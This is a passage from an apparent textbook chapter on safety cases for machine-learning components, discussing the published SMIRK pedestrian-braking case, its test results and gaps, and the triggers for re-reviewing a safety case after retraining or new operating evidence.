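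| What reopens the decision | A retrained network, a new camera or a changed confirmation rule. A new airport or sign design. Use of the detector for automatic braking. More missed signs than the target allows. Evidence that pilots have become less watchful. |
| Approval | The model version, the people who accepted the remaining doubts, the date, and the date of the next review. |

The record separates the two claims because they rely on the network to different degrees. If the network missed every sign, the alert claim would lose all its support, but the pilot's lookout would still support the aircraft claim. A reviewer who saw only one of the claims could easily overestimate or underestimate how much the safety case relies on the network.

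The review date matters even if nobody changes the system. Pai warns that the network's miss rate may drift as the mix of images in operation changes. New taxiway lighting could have this effect, and the airport would have no reason to tell the detector's developer about it.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) for the ML component of SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. They also released the code, training data and test reports. They believe it was the first complete use of AMLAS by a team that did not include its inventors.

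SMIRK runs only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is a country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image is unfamiliar, and a few conventional rules check that the result is physically plausible. If these checks pass, the car brakes as hard as it can.

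The team identified two hazards. The first is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The second is "ghost braking", in which the car brakes when no pedestrian is in the way. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The system requirement covers both hazards because it requires SMIRK to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

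The check for unfamiliar images is meant to prevent ghost braking. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Because the autoencoder was trained on images of pedestrians, it should reconstruct pedestrians well and other objects badly. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, SMIRK does not brake, and the driver remains in control. After rejecting an object once, SMIRK continues to ignore it. The check was unreliable at close range, so the team applied it only to objects at least 10 metres away.

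Engineers who had not helped to develop the model tested it on 208,884 new images. The table gives the main requirements and results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
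| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 metres | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the check, the detector exceeded the limit on false detections, partly because it detected some pyramids as pedestrians. The check rejected all the geometric shapes, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The check therefore reduces ghost braking but makes the safety case rely more on the driver.

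The test images contained three simulated people who were not in the training images: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. In the published figures, the construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, or 92%. The check apparently flagged many images of him as unfamiliar, although SMIRK's domain explicitly includes road workers. The team's log of known errors includes distant children and partly hidden pedestrians, but not construction workers.

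The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two encounters, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before one impact, but hardly at all before the other. In 13 encounters with geometric shapes, SMIRK never braked.

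Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They did not systematically examine how the safety case would apply to one, or how it would change if the car had other assistance systems. The simulator contains only the objects someone adds to it, so the images have very little variety among non-pedestrian objects. The absence of ghost braking for cones and cubes is therefore weak evidence about how SMIRK would respond to animals, road signs or shadows. All simulated pedestrians also had the same radar signature, and Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

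### What a complete diagram can hide

A common objection to safety cases is that a tidy diagram can hide a weak argument. SMIRK's safety case supports this objection. It has evidence for every branch of the AMLAS diagrams, and the independent testers concluded that the component met all its requirements. But the limit for sequences of five images is 1% in the requirements and 3% in the test results, and the measured 2.3% meets only the looser limit. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may be a simple mistake. The diagram refers to the documents that contain the two limits but doesn't show the limits themselves.

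The origin of a number can be just as hard to find. Borg and colleagues took the 93% target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked by experiment that it suited SMIRK. They did not derive it from a tolerable rate of collisions, so meeting it does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Paterson and colleagues say that developers may need to justify each piece of context in the scoping argument, but they leave these justifications out of their diagram to keep it clear. This is reasonable in a template, but a developer who copies it may forget that the justifications are missing. However, Gohar and colleagues note that a diagram quickly becomes unwieldy if it includes everything, so they keep the details on separate cards.

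Cards and records can also mislead. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors list and answer many minor doubts but leave out the serious ones. A long list of resolved doubts is therefore evidence of a strong safety case only if someone independent has looked for missing ones.

A reviewer can learn more by tracing one number from the hazard to the test result than by checking that every box has a reference. Tracing a number this way reveals the discrepancy in SMIRK. A reviewer can do this only because Borg and colleagues published both the requirements and the results, which is a good reason to write safety cases in this form.

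The reviewer should also be able to find out who accepted each doubt. SMIRK's industrial partners were very reluctant to be named in connection with anything that might suggest legal liability, so the project removed most of the information about who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this omission threatens the validity of their work, but they probably could not have published the research demonstrator without it. The record for a vehicle on public roads would need to name a person with the authority to accept the risk.

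### Changes that reopen the decision

A safety case for a conventional system can often stay unchanged until the next design change or certification. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this does not work for many AI systems, partly because the company using a model may not know when the supplier updates it. They propose three connected tools. The first builds a new version of the safety case after each change or test, the second helps independent assessors check it, and the third stores the approved versions so that oversight bodies can trace what changed.

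Their main concern is generative AI, and their case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, so they provide no evidence about vehicles. An aircraft manufacturer can also freeze a network's parameters, which avoids unannounced updates. But the proposal would suit a robot company that buys its detector from a supplier. The reliance record should identify the exact version of the detector, and the robot should run only that version. An automatic tool can replace an old test result with a new one, but someone still has to decide whether the side claims hold.

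Showing that a retrained model is at least as good as the old one is not enough if the safety case also relies on a guard, because the guard may catch a smaller share of the new model's errors (Section 7). Suppose the old detector missed 100 of 10,000 obstacles, and radar braking stopped the vehicle for 99 of those. The retrained detector misses only 80, but radar braking fails for eight of them because they reflect radar poorly, so the vehicle now hits eight obstacles instead of one. The claims about the guard therefore need another review after retraining, but the hazard analysis and the calculation of stopping distances can usually stay as they are if the component's role has not changed.

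A new operating area changes the environment description, which AMLAS uses in its first and last stages. To include night driving, SMIRK's developers would need new requirements, training images and tests, and probably a new threshold for unfamiliar images. They already compare the colours in new images with the existing data, so they would notice that night images were different. They might not notice a change that the images do not show, such as a move to a region where drivers pay less attention and are less likely to brake when SMIRK fails to.

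Operating experience can also contradict the safety case when nobody has changed anything. Suppose a delivery robot's safety case predicts that its guard will intervene once in 1,000 hours, or about five times in 5,000 hours. If the prediction is right and the interventions are independent, the chance of ten or more in 5,000 hours is only about 3%, so ten would be a sensible review trigger to record. Choosing the number in advance makes it harder to dismiss each intervention as a special case.

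The review then has to establish why the guard intervened. If the ML component made twice as many dangerous errors as predicted, and the guard still misses the same share of them, the risk of harm has doubled even though every recorded intervention was a success. If the extra interventions were false alarms, the robot is stopping unnecessarily, perhaps in the middle of a crossing. The operator should also be suspicious if the guard has not intervened at all, because when five interventions are expected, the chance of seeing none is less than 1%. The ML component may be better than predicted, or the guard may have stopped working.
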